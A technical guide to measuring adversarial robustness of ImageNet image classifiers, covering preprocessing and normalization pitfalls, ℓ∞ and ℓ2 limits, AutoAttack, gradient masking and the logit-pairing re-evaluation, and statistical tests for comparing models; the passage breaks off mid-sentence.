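Salman and colleagues' robust ResNet-50 and PyTorch's V1 weights both take 224 by 224 pixel images. The preprocessing code for each model often comes from a different library, and differences in that code can change either model's accuracy. They can also change what a perturbation limit of 4/255 means, because some code applies the attack to normalized pixel values instead of the original ones.

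### From the file to the prediction

For a photograph of 500 by 375 pixels stored as a JPEG, the usual steps are:

1. Decoding turns the compressed file into three whole numbers per pixel, from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue.
2. Resizing shrinks the picture until its shorter side is 256 pixels, which gives 341 by 256. Each new pixel is a weighted average of nearby old ones, and the interpolation method sets the weights.
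3. Cropping keeps the central 224 by 224 pixels, about 57% of the resized picture.
4. Scaling divides every value by 255, so that it lies between 0 and 1.
5. Normalization subtracts a mean from each colour and divides the result by a standard deviation.
6. The network computes a score for each of the thousand categories, and the highest score gives the prediction.

Libraries differ at several of these steps. MMClassification, a toolkit for training image classifiers, has a setting that puts the colours in red, green, blue order, because some decoders supply blue first. PyTorch resizes the shorter side to 256 pixels for its V1 weights but to 232 for V2, so the V2 crop keeps 70% of this photograph instead of 57%. Madry Lab describes its test images as resized to 256 by 256, which, taken literally, would squash a wide photograph into a square. The example code from Croce and colleagues sets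 only the shorter side, which keeps the proportions. Madry Lab's code may well keep them too, but a researcher should check.

An unnecessary preprocessing step can change a ranking. For their leaderboard of models tested on artificially corrupted images, Croce and colleagues at first resized every picture to 256 pixels and cropped it to 224, although the pictures were already 224 pixels wide. This cut off almost a quarter of each picture. When they removed the step in May 2022, the top two models swapped places.

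A researcher measuring the effect of adversarial training can run the first four steps once, save the resulting numbers and give them to both models. This also prevents small differences caused by software versions, which Croce and colleagues avoid by fixing PyTorch at 1.7.1 and torchvision at 0.8.2. A company choosing a model should instead prepare the images as each developer recommends, because it would do the same in its product.

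### Where the attack should act

The attack should come after scaling and before normalization, because the limit of 4/255 refers to colour values between 0 and 1.

Someone who can only upload a file has to make the changes before resizing, which is a different threat model. The file in this example has 562,500 values, but cropping discards changes near the edges, and resizing averages neighbouring changes. With bilinear interpolation, changes of up to 4/255 in the file can't change any value in the resized picture by more than 4/255. An attacker who works directly on the cropped picture therefore has at least as much freedom as one who can only upload a file.

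If the attack comes before normalization, normalization has to be part of the attacked model. Let g be the network, and μ and σ the mean and standard deviation of each colour. The attack should then treat the following function as the model:

$$f(x) = g\!\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

PyTorch automatically computes the gradient through the subtraction and division used in normalization. Preprocessing in Croce and colleagues' ImageNet example ends with scaling, so a network that needs normalized images has to normalize them itself. The attack code in MadryLab's robustness library normalizes images internally, using the dataset's mean and standard deviation. The documentation advises against switching this off unless the user's own loss function normalizes the image.

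MMClassification normalizes images while loading them. This is fine for measuring clean accuracy, but an attack applied after this step would change the normalized values instead of the original pixel values.

### How 4/255 becomes 0.9/255

MMClassification's standard deviations for red, green and blue are 58.395, 57.12 and 57.375 on the scale from 0 to 255, or 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225 on the scale from 0 to 1. If an attack changes a normalized value by Δz, the colour itself changes by Δx = σΔz. An attack that limits Δz to 4/255 therefore allows only

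$$|\Delta x| \;\le\; 0.225 \times \frac{4}{255} \;\approx\; \frac{0.9}{255}$$

A colour value stored as 120 can then move only between 119.1 and 120.9, instead of between 116 and 124. To allow the full 4/255, the limit on the normalized values would have to be about 0.07.

The weaker attack makes the model look more robust than it is. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem has 75.9% clean accuracy, 66.9% robust accuracy at 2/255 and 56.1% at 4/255. A straight line between the first two figures gives about 72% at 0.9/255, so attacking at 0.9/255 instead of 4/255 would raise this model's measured robust accuracy by roughly 16 points.

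The mistake distorts the comparison most when it affects only one of the models. If the robust model normalizes internally but the researcher normalizes the standard model's images before attacking them, the perturbation limit is 0.9/255 for the standard model and 4/255 for the robust model. The benefit of adversarial training would then look smaller than it is.

Attacking normalized images can also make a model look less robust than it is. The attack library Torchattacks requires image values between 0 and 1, but normalized values run from about −2.1 to 2.6. A red value of 0, for example, becomes −2.12 after normalization. An attack that clips its results to between 0 and 1 would raise this to 0, which corresponds to a red value of about 124 out of 255, a change of 124 steps instead of 4.

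Some attack libraries define ε relative to the range of the data. MindSpore's reference page *mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks* describes it as a proportion of that range. An older version of Foolbox multiplies ε by the difference between the highest and lowest values that the user declares. If those values are 0 and 1, an ε of 4/255 has its usual meaning. If the user normalizes the images and declares −2.12 and 2.64, the same ε allows a change of about 4.3/255 in the original colours.

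The researcher can detect these mistakes by printing the smallest and largest values that enter the attack. For a batch of ordinary photographs, these values should be close to 0 and 1. Negative values mean that the images are already normalized.

### Different input sizes under one ℓ∞ limit

Croce and colleagues let each ImageNet model on RobustBench keep its own preprocessing and input size, which they treat as design choices like the architecture. They set the perturbation limit to 4/255 for every model because an ℓ∞ limit applies to each input value separately, however many there are. They concede that the attacker's options are "not fully comparable" across models with different input sizes. At 320 by 320 pixels, for example, an attacker can alter 307,200 values, about twice as many as at 224 by 224.

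Their rule is reasonable for ranking complete classifiers, since a user would run each one at its intended input size. It is less suitable for judging training methods, because a difference between two entries may come partly from input size.

Robust accuracy can rise when pictures are larger than the training size, even though a larger picture gives the attacker more values to change. Singh and colleagues took eight robust models trained only at 224 pixels and tested them at sizes from 192 to 384 pixels without retraining them. For the vision transformers, they interpolated the position embeddings, which encode where each patch lies in the picture. Every model was most robust at 256 or 288 pixels. Compared with 224 pixels, the best size raised robust accuracy by 0.2 to 2.2 points and clean accuracy by 0 to 2.2 points.

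For ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem, they also varied the perturbation limit. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| ε-test (ℓ∞) | 192 pixels | 224 pixels | 256 pixels | 288 pixels | 320 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 74.1 | 75.9 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 77.2 |
| 2/255 | 64.6 | 66.9 | 67.9 | 68.6 | 68.4 |
| 4/255 | 53.0 | 56.1 | 57.3 | 57.2 | 56.6 |
| 6/255 | 41.0 | 43.8 | 44.4 | 44.5 | 43.0 |
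| 8/255 | 29.5 | 30.4 | 31.0 | 29.8 | 27.9 |

A larger image improves recognition but also gives the attacker more values to change, which matters more as ε grows. Going from 224 to 320 pixels raises clean accuracy by 1.3 points but lowers robust accuracy at 8/255 by 2.5 points. At 4/255, robust accuracy still rises because the improved recognition outweighs the effect of the additional values to change.

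These effects can matter in a close comparison. At 256 pixels, this model's 57.3% would move it from ninth to eighth place among RobustBench 1.1.1's ImageNet models without further training. Standard models often gain from larger test images too. Testing this robust model at 256 pixels and its standard counterpart at 224 would make the accuracy gap look 1.0 point smaller than testing both at 224. The main comparison should therefore use one size for both models. A second comparison can test each model at its own best size, as long as the researcher chooses that size on separate images.

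### Why an ℓ2 limit depends on image size

An ℓ2 limit applies to the whole picture, so its effect on each value depends on how many values there are. A square picture with sides of s pixels has 3s² values. If an attacker changes every one of them by the full ℓ∞ limit ε, the ℓ2 length of the perturbation is

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{3s^2\,\varepsilon^2} = \sqrt{3}\;s\,\varepsilon$$

At ε = 4/255, this is about 6.1 for a picture of 224 pixels and 8.7 for one of 320. The maximum length grows in proportion to the side of the picture, although the limit on each value stays the same. A fixed ℓ2 limit, on the other hand, allows a smaller average change in a larger picture:

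| Side (pixels) | Greatest ℓ2 length within ℓ∞ 4/255 | Change per value when an ℓ2 change of 3.0 is spread evenly | ℓ2 limit with the same change per value as 3.0 at 224 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 6.1 | 1.97/255 | 3.00 |
| 256 | 7.0 | 1.73/255 | 3.43 |
| 288 | 7.8 | 1.53/255 | 3.86 |
| 320 | 8.7 | 1.38/255 | 4.29 |

An attack with an ℓ2 limit of 3.0 is weaker against a model that takes 320-pixel images than against one that takes 224-pixel images. If an attacked image is enlarged from 224 to 320 pixels, the perturbation looks almost the same, but its ℓ2 norm grows by a factor of about 1.43 because it covers more pixels.

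Singh and colleagues raised the ℓ2 limit in proportion to the image's side length, starting from 2 at 224 pixels. They found that larger images still improved ℓ2 robustness only marginally. They also point out that raising the limit can make the attack stronger, because the attacker can change more colour values by the maximum amount. A limit of 2 is enough to change four values from 0 to 1, and the limit of 2.86 at 320 pixels is enough to change eight. Testing both models at the same image size avoids having to choose between a fixed limit and an adjusted one.

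### Testing under both norms

Testing only under ℓ∞ favours MadryLab's ℓ∞ models, which were trained against that kind of attack, and testing only under ℓ2 likewise favours its ℓ2 model. Each threat model allows changes that the other forbids, so a good result in one doesn't guarantee a good result in the other. A fair comparison therefore needs results for the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and standard models under both norms.

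In *Input manipulation with pre-trained models*, a guide to MadryLab's robustness library, changing the norm takes one setting. The perturbation limit ε and the step size also need to change. If ε stays at 4/255 after a switch to ℓ2, the whole perturbation is limited to a length of about 0.016, and even a standard model may look robust.

Singh and colleagues tested many models trained against ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255 under three norms. In the table, the first ConvNeXt-T comes from Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, the Swin-B from Liu and colleagues, and the rest from Singh and colleagues:

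| Model trained at ℓ∞ 4/255 | Clean (%) | ℓ∞, 4/255 (%) | ℓ2, 2 (%) | ℓ1, 75 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T (Debenedetti and colleagues) | 71.60 | 44.40 | 45.32 | 21.76 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 72.40 | 48.60 | 38.02 | 14.88 |
| ConvNeXt-T, convolutional stem | 72.72 | 49.46 | 48.42 | 24.52 |
| Swin-B | 76.16 | 56.16 | 47.86 | 23.91 |
| ConvNeXt-B, convolutional stem | 75.90 | 56.14 | 49.12 | 23.34 |
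| ViT-B, convolutional stem | 76.30 | 54.66 | 56.30 | 32.06 |

The two ConvNeXt-T models without a convolutional stem have the same architecture and were trained against the same kind of attack. Singh and colleagues' version is 4.20 points more robust under ℓ∞ but 7.30 points less robust under ℓ2. Their heavier augmentation may partly explain the lower ℓ2 robustness, since it had the same effect on this network in their ablation.

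The ranking of the larger models also depends on the norm. ConvNeXt-B is 1.48 points ahead of ViT-B under ℓ∞ but 7.18 points behind under ℓ2. Someone who saw only the ℓ∞ results would choose ConvNeXt-B as the more robust model, but attackers aren't limited to ℓ∞ perturbations.

Comparisons across a row are less informative. ViT-B has higher accuracy under the ℓ2 attack than under the ℓ∞ attack, even though it was never trained against ℓ2 changes. This may only mean that an ℓ2 limit of 2 is mild for this model. A different limit could reverse the order.

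Singh and colleagues trained no models against ℓ2 attacks, so their results can't be used to predict how MadryLab's ℓ2 model would do under ℓ∞ attacks. Its ℓ∞ robustness has to be measured directly.

### Checks before the attack

The first check is to reproduce the published clean accuracy on the same images the source used. Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50 should score 64.02% on RobustBench's sample, not the 63.86% they report.

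If accuracy is close to 0.1%, the order of the labels is probably wrong, because random guessing among a thousand categories gives the same result. PyTorch users commonly number the categories by the alphabetical order of their folder names, but other lists use a different order. Some older networks also have 1,001 outputs, with an extra background category at the start, which shifts every label by one. SecML's *Testing attacks against RobustBench models*, a tutorial for another security library, prints the names of the predicted and correct categories for one image as a simple check. For ImageNet, a few dozen images from different categories make a better check.

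Both networks also need to be in evaluation mode. In training mode, batch normalization makes the prediction for one image depend on the others in its batch. PyTorch also updates the stored averages on every forward pass in this mode, so even a test on unperturbed images can alter the model. The example code in MadryLab's *robustness package* switches to evaluation mode before the attack.

To confirm that a model is in evaluation mode, the researcher can run one picture alone and then in a batch. Its scores should agree apart from tiny rounding differences. Repeating the same batch can reveal other sources of randomness, such as dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. A copy of AutoAttack's code on Hugging Face checks for random outputs before the attack starts.

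Last, the researcher runs a short trial attack on a few images to measure the actual perturbation. After converting any normalized values back to the scale from 0 to 1, the researcher subtracts the original image from the altered one and takes the largest absolute difference. For an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, this should be about 0.0157 for both models and should exceed the limit only by rounding error. In Croce and colleagues' CIFAR-10 example with a limit of 8/255, AutoAttack reports a maximum of 0.03137, which matches the limit. For an ℓ2 attack, the researcher measures the ℓ2 norm of the difference instead.

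This measurement can also reveal a limit copied from the wrong dataset. The example code in RobustBench's ImageNet instructions sets ε to 8/255, the usual limit for CIFAR-10, although the ImageNet leaderboard uses 4/255. Using 8/255 would lower the robust accuracy of Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B from 56.1% to 30.4%.

Rounding ε has a smaller effect. An older version of Croce and colleagues' CIFAR-10 leaderboard marks several models whose developers used 0.031, or 7.9/255, instead of 8/255. On ImageNet, rounding 4/255 up to 0.016 gives 4.08/255, which would lower the accuracy of the same ConvNeXt-B by about half a point.

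If the researcher saves the altered pictures and reloads them, the measurement should come after reloading. JPEG compression alone can change a colour value by more than 4 steps and can remove part of the perturbation that fooled the network.

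## Measuring robust accuracy and its uncertainty

To measure robust accuracy, the researcher attacks both checkpoints using the same images and perturbation limit, then counts the correct answers. The count depends on how good the attack is and which images are in the test set, so two equally robust checkpoints can get different scores.

### Why every attack gives an upper bound

An attack tries only a small selection of the allowed changes to an image, so it may miss one that would fool the model. Missed adversarial examples can only raise the score, so for any attack A the true robust accuracy R satisfies

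$$R \le R_A$$

A researcher who uses several attacks should count an image as robust only if all of them fail on it. The resulting accuracy is no higher than the lowest accuracy under any single attack. Averaging the accuracies from the separate attacks gives a looser upper bound on robust accuracy, and Croce and colleagues list this averaging among the flaws of DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark.

Subtracting one upper bound from another doesn't give a bound on the difference. If the attack overestimates the robust accuracy of two models by u₁ and u₂, the measured difference is

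$$(R_1 - R_2) + (u_1 - u_2)$$

An attack's errors cancel in a comparison of two models only if they are equal. Suppose both models have a true robust accuracy of 40%, but the attack misses adversarial examples for 6% of the images on the first model and 3% on the second. The scores are then 46% and 43%, and the first model appears to lead by 3 points.

### How gradients can mislead an attack

One cause of unequal errors is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients give an attack little useful direction although adversarial examples exist. A network gives each category i a score zᵢ, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities pᵢ. PGD usually tries to raise the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where y is the correct category. The gradient of that loss with respect to the image is

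$$\sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\big(\nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y\big)$$

If the network assigns the correct category a probability close to one, the probability pᵢ of every wrong category is close to zero, and so is the gradient.

Suppose a network gives the correct category a logit of 10 and its only serious rival a logit of 8, so the correct category has a probability of about 88%. If all the logits are multiplied by 100, the rival's probability falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for the usual 32-bit number format and is stored as zero. The gradient is then exactly zero, PGD never moves the image, and the researcher counts the image as robust. But multiplying all the logits by the same positive number never changes which one is highest, so the original and scaled networks give every image the same label and are equally robust.

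Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, examined a published CIFAR-10 model. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and 100 steps of PGD had little effect. When they divided the logits by a constant, the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of robust accuracy.

### The logit-pairing checkpoint

A better-known failure involved an ImageNet model. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed training a network to give similar logits to a picture and its attacked version. Their method minimises

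$$L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda\, D\big(f(\theta,x),\, f(\theta,x+\delta^*)\big)$$

where f gives the logits, D measures how far apart they are, λ sets the weight of this second term and δ* is the change that the attack found. They claimed the best accuracy so far on ImageNet, both against attackers who know the weights and against those who don't. At an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255, they reported 27.9%, compared with 1.5% for ordinary adversarial training. The attacks were targeted, meaning that the attacker had to produce one particular wrong label.

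Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the developers' released checkpoint. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 in the developers' own evaluation code lowered accuracy considerably. They then ran their own version of PGD with up to 1,000 steps, which reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced the chosen wrong label on 98.6% of images. When any wrong label counted as a success, accuracy was 0.1%.

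Engstrom and colleagues' plots of the loss around test images suggest why 20 steps weren't enough. The loss surface was sometimes bumpier than an ordinary network's and lower close to the original image, so PGD needed more steps to reach an adversarial example. The training had made the search slower without making the model robust. They also noted that, unlike standard adversarial training, the method computed the classification loss on unmodified images and used a training attack that aimed at particular wrong labels instead of looking for the worst case.

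Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said privately that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released. The re-evaluation therefore shows that the released checkpoint wasn't robust, but not what the unreleased models would have scored. Anyone who relied on the published 27.9% when using the checkpoint would have greatly overestimated its robustness. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) soon described the general problem.

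### AutoAttack's four components

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that a researcher would not have to choose a step size or a loss function for each model. It combines four attacks:

| Attack | Method | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | Follows the gradient of the usual loss, adjusting the step size automatically | 1 run of 100 steps |
| Targeted APGD with the DLR loss | Searches for a chosen wrong label with a loss that rescaling cannot affect | 9 target labels, 100 steps each |
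| Targeted FAB | Searches for the smallest change that produces an error | 9 target labels, 100 steps each |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes, using the model's outputs but no gradients | 5,000 queries |

APGD, or Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of 2ε (8/255 when ε is 4/255) so that it can search the whole allowed set. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far. It does the same if neither the best loss nor the step size has changed since the last check. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 models. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD gave a lower robust accuracy than the best of the six on 32 of the models.

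The DLR loss, short for difference of logits ratio, addresses the rescaling problem. In its untargeted form it is

$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. For logits of 10, 8 and 5 with the first one correct, the loss is −2/5, or −0.4. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives −200/500, which is the same. The targeted form replaces the strongest rival with the chosen label and changes the denominator slightly. Nine target labels cover every possible error on CIFAR-10, but only 9 of the 999 wrong labels on ImageNet, so the targeted searches are less complete there.

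AutoAttack runs its components in sequence, and each one attacks only the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models and found that 13 had robust accuracy more than 10 points below what their developers reported. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack.

Running the attack for more steps exposed the logit-pairing model's weakness, but that check alone isn't enough, because PGD with a fixed step size can stop improving long before it has found all the adversarial examples within the perturbation limit. MadryLab tested its models with 20 and 100 PGD steps and decided that the results were close enough to make further steps unnecessary. Its CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, trained at ℓ∞ 8/255, scored 53.49% with 20 steps and 53.29% with 100, but 49.25% under AutoAttack on an early version of the RobustBench leaderboard.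 Its ImageNet model trained at ℓ∞ 4/255 scored 33.38% under 100-step PGD and 29.22% under AutoAttack on RobustBench's images.

### Which models RobustBench excludes or flags

RobustBench's three entry rules (useful gradients, no randomness and no optimisation during classification) exclude models on which standard attacks can fail. If a model first rounds colour values to a few levels, for example, its gradients can be zero for most inputs, so a gradient-based attack can't use them to decide how to change the image. Randomness during classification makes the gradients noisy and changes what robust accuracy means. If the model solves an optimisation problem to classify an image, computing gradients through that problem is difficult or takes a great deal of computation.

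Croce and colleagues don't claim that the models RobustBench excludes can never be robust. The RobustBench package page warns that excluded defences often only make attacks harder, but it makes an exception for methods with concrete provable guarantees. For other excluded models, a researcher needs an adaptive attack, designed for the particular defence.

AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of models that meet the rules, so Croce and colleagues added a warning that appears if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, or 10 images out of 5,000. Square Attack uses less information than the gradient-based attacks, so it should rarely find adversarial examples that they all missed. A CIFAR-10 model prompted this rule. Its developers reported 52.4% robust accuracy, but AutoAttack gave 18.50%, and Square Attack with 30 random starts instead of one lowered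 it to 7.40%. A flagged model therefore needs further attacks before its score is used in a comparison.

### MadryLab's accuracy table

MadryLab tested its ImageNet ResNet-50s at several perturbation limits (ε-test). The tables below give accuracy in per cent, with two rows for each model, one for 20 PGD steps and one for 100. The step size was 2.5 times ε-test divided by the number of steps, so an attack with 20 steps at ε-test = 4/255 used a step size of 0.5/255.

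| Model | PGD steps | Clean | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ2 1.0 | ℓ2 2.0 | ℓ2 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20 | 76.13 | 3.35 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Standard | 100 | 76.13 | 2.98 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Trained at ℓ2 3.0 | 20 | 57.90 | 54.42 | 50.67 | 43.04 | 35.16 |
| Trained at ℓ2 3.0 | 100 | 57.90 | 54.42 | 50.67 | 43.02 | 35.09 |

The standard model has lost nearly all its accuracy by ε = 0.5. Spread evenly over the image, a change of that size moves each colour value by only a third of a step on the 0–255 scale. At ε = 3, the model's accuracy is close to the 0.1% that random guessing would give. Another standard model would probably also score close to zero there, even if it resisted small changes twice as well. Comparing standard models therefore requires values of ε well below 0.5.

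The table also has no results between ε = 0 and ε = 0.5, the range in which the adversarially trained model overtakes the standard one. The standard model is 18.23 points ahead on clean images and about 51 points behind at ε = 0.5. Linear interpolation puts the crossing at about ε = 0.13, but the real crossing is probably at a smaller ε, because the standard model's accuracy is likely to fall fastest at the start.

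| Model | PGD steps | Clean | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ∞ 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20 | 76.13 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Standard | 100 | 76.13 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Trained at ℓ∞ 4/255 | 20 | 62.42 | 33.58 | 13.13 | 1.53 |
| Trained at ℓ∞ 4/255 | 100 | 62.42 | 33.38 | 12.73 | 1.37 |
| Trained at ℓ∞ 8/255 | 20 | 47.91 | 33.06 | 19.63 | 5.00 |
| Trained at ℓ∞ 8/255 | 100 | 47.91 | 33.03 | 19.52 | 4.82 |

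The two robust models have almost the same accuracy under attack at 4/255, although their clean accuracies differ by 14.5 points. The attack lowers the accuracy of the model trained at 4/255 by almost 29 points and that of the model trained at 8/255 by about 15. The 8/255 model would therefore seem far more robust if only the drop were reported, but the two would seem equal if only robust accuracy were. Reporting both clean and robust accuracy avoids this confusion.

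The near-tie depends on the perturbation limit used. The two models score almost the same at 4/255, RobustBench's usual ImageNet limit, because it is very close to the point where their ranking switches. Linear interpolation between the results at 4/255 and 8/255 puts that point at about 4.3/255 for 20 attack steps and 4.2/255 for 100. The model trained at 4/255 has higher robust accuracy below that point, and the other model has higher robust accuracy above it.

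Training at the perturbation limit used for testing doesn't always give the highest robust accuracy. When MadryLab's CIFAR-10 models are tested with a 20-step attack at an ℓ2 limit of 0.25, the model trained at 0.25 scores 81.21%, while the one trained at 0.5 scores 82.34%.

### From one limit to a robustness curve

A robustness curve gives robust accuracy at every limit. To construct it, the researcher looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the model misclassify each image. If dᵢ is the size of that perturbation for image i, with dᵢ = 0 for images the model already gets wrong, the curve for N images is

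$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\,d_i > \varepsilon\,]$$

The symbol **1** equals 1 if the condition holds for an image and 0 otherwise. The height of the curve at ε = 0 is clean accuracy. Each image adds 1/N to the height until ε reaches dᵢ, so the area under the whole curve equals the average dᵢ, or the average smallest perturbation.

That average is a convenient summary, but it can hide important differences. Here are two imaginary models tested on five images, with perturbations in units of 1/255:

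| | Smallest perturbations | Clean (%) | At 4/255 (%) | At 8/255 (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0, 1, 3, 5, 9 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 3.6 |
| Model B | 0, 0, 5, 6, 7 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 3.6 |

Model A is more accurate on clean images and at a perturbation size of 8/255, model B is more accurate at 4/255, and their average accuracies are equal. The full curve of accuracy against perturbation size shows where each model is better.

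An attack with a fixed limit can also estimate the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Dong, Fu and colleagues did this in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* with a binary search, running 20 steps of an iterative attack at each limit they tried. Six rounds of halving would narrow a range of 16/255 to 0.25/255, using 120 steps per image. They also plotted accuracy against attack strength, which can reveal when a longer attack would find more errors. Their ImageNet tests included a ResNet-50 trained with adversarial logit pairing.

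An adversarial example at one limit is also valid at every larger limit. If an attack succeeds on an image at 2/255 but fails at 4/255, the researcher should count it as a success at both. Otherwise, measured robust accuracy could rise with ε, which is impossible for true robust accuracy.

### What Adversarial Frontiers adds

In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues proposed judging models by their whole curves. They tested 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models on 1,000 images each, using attacks that search directly for the smallest perturbation. From a pool of these attacks, they built three combinations, which use up to 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 forward and backward passes per image. They chose the combinations using 17 of the models and checked them on the other 13.

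When Scionis and colleagues varied the perturbation limit ε under ℓ∞ attacks, all 10 ImageNet models moved at least two places in the ranking. Only one pair of ℓ∞ curves changed order above the usual benchmark limit, so most of the reordering probably happens at smaller limits.

The Defense Optimality Index ranks models without requiring a choice of ε. For each image, it finds the smallest perturbation that fools each model and takes the largest of these, as if an ideal defender could use the most robust model for every image. A model's index is the area under its curve of robust accuracy against ε, divided by the area under the ideal defender's curve. At 4/255, a model by Rodriguez-Munoz and colleagues has the highest robust accuracy under AutoAttack, 53.9%, which is one more image in 1,000 than a model by Singh and colleagues. The Singh model has the highest index, 83.9%, and the Rodriguez-Munoz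 model is fourth with 75.0%.

The index depends on which models are compared, so adding a very robust one can lower the others' scores. The area also includes large perturbations that may matter little to a user. All the attacks in the pool use gradients, so masked gradients can inflate the whole curve. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding attacks that don't use gradients.

AutoAttack is also sometimes stronger than their attacks. At ℓ∞ 4/255, it gives a lower robust accuracy than their largest combination on eight of the ten ImageNet models. The largest difference is 0.9 points, for MadryLab's ℓ∞ model (32.2% under AutoAttack and 33.1% under the combination). But at an ℓ2 limit of 3.0, the combination is stronger on all ten models, by 0.4 to 4.8 points. It therefore makes sense to use AutoAttack for the ℓ∞ benchmark limit and smallest-perturbation attacks for the curve,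 and to keep the lower result wherever both are available.

The ℓ2 results also show how little ℓ∞ training can help against another norm. MadryLab's ℓ∞ model scores only 3.4% at an ℓ2 radius of 3.0, while the lab's ℓ2 model scores about 35% under PGD. The two scores come from different images and attacks, but those differences are far too small to explain a gap of more than 30 points.

### A ranking that changed with the attack

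In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, a study that also tested people, Reznik and colleagues report results under both 100-step PGD and AutoAttack for 17 further robust models. All the figures come from the same 1,000 ImageNet images at ℓ∞ 4/255. AutoAttack's scores are lower than PGD's by between 1.1 and 6.0 points, depending on the model, and this is enough to change the order of two pairs:

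| Model | Clean (%) | 100-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-50-2 (Chen and colleagues) | 69.6 | 48.4 | 42.4 |
| XCiT-S12, a small transformer (Debenedetti and colleagues) | 74.5 | 46.0 | 43.1 |
| Swin-L (Rodriguez-Munoz and colleagues) | 79.6 | 58.9 | 55.5 |
| ViT-B, convolutional stem (Singh and colleagues) | 76.8 | 57.9 | 56.0 |

The Wide ResNet leads XCiT-S12 by 2.4 points under PGD but trails it by 0.7 points under AutoAttack. Both attacks give upper bounds on robust accuracy, and AutoAttack's are lower and therefore closer to the true values, so the Wide ResNet's lead under PGD is not good evidence that it is more robust. However, the 0.7-point gap under AutoAttack is only 7 images out of 1,000, which is weak evidence that XCiT-S12 is more robust.

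### Uncertainty from the choice of images

If a model labels a share p of n randomly chosen images correctly, an approximate 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on all such images is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The interval is widest at 50%:

| Number of images | 95% interval near 50% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 points |
| 50,000 | ±0.4 points |

RobustBench's fixed sample has 5,000 images because Croce and colleagues considered the full validation set of 50,000 too large for attacks that take a lot of compute. They published the image numbers, so anyone can use the same sample. Scores can differ noticeably between samples. For example, Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B with a convolutional stem scores 56.14% under AutoAttack on those 5,000 images and 58.5% on Reznik and colleagues' 1,000. Chance could easily produce that difference, so a researcher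 shouldn't compare one model's score on the first set with another's on the second.

The formula fails when robust accuracy is near zero. For the standard ResNet-50 on RobustBench, which got none of 5,000 images right under attack, it gives an interval of zero width. It is better to say that the true robust accuracy is probably below about 3/5,000, or 0.06%.

The interval covers only the uncertainty from sampling images. It doesn't account for adversarial examples that the attack missed, so the true robust accuracy may lie below the whole interval. Randomness within AutoAttack matters much less. When Croce and colleagues attacked Salman and colleagues' robust ResNet-18 with four random seeds, the average robust accuracy was 25.31% and the standard deviation was 0.01 points, equivalent to less than one image.

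### A paired test on the same images

Checking whether two separate intervals overlap wastes information when both models have seen the same images. Many pictures are easy for both models or hard for both, and these say nothing about which one is better. Let b be the number of images that only the first model labels correctly under attack, and c the number that only the second does. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and McNemar's test uses

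$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

A value beyond ±1.96 would be unusual if the models were equally accurate.

For XCiT-S12 and the Wide ResNet under AutoAttack, b − c is 7, but the accuracy table doesn't show b and c separately. Suppose XCiT-S12 alone is right on 107 images and the Wide ResNet alone on 100. Then

$$z = \frac{7}{\sqrt{207}} \approx 0.49$$

If the models were equally robust, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 63% of the time. The interval for the difference is 0.7 ± 2.8 points; treating the two sets of answers as independent would widen it to ±4.3. Even the Wide ResNet's lead of 24 images under PGD would be significant only if the models disagreed on fewer than about 150 images.

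At the same rate of disagreement, the researcher would need roughly 16,000 images for a 0.7-point difference to be significant. A paired test requires the result for each image, so it is worth saving those results as well as the totals. When b + c is small, an exact binomial test is more reliable than the formula.

### Why more images cannot replace more training runs

A paired test can show that one downloaded checkpoint is more robust than another on this kind of image, but not that its training method is better, because another run of the same method would produce somewhat different weights. Reznik and colleagues had only one checkpoint of each model and note that they can't tell the effect of a model family from the effect of a particular training run.

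For one run of each method, the standard error of the difference is approximately

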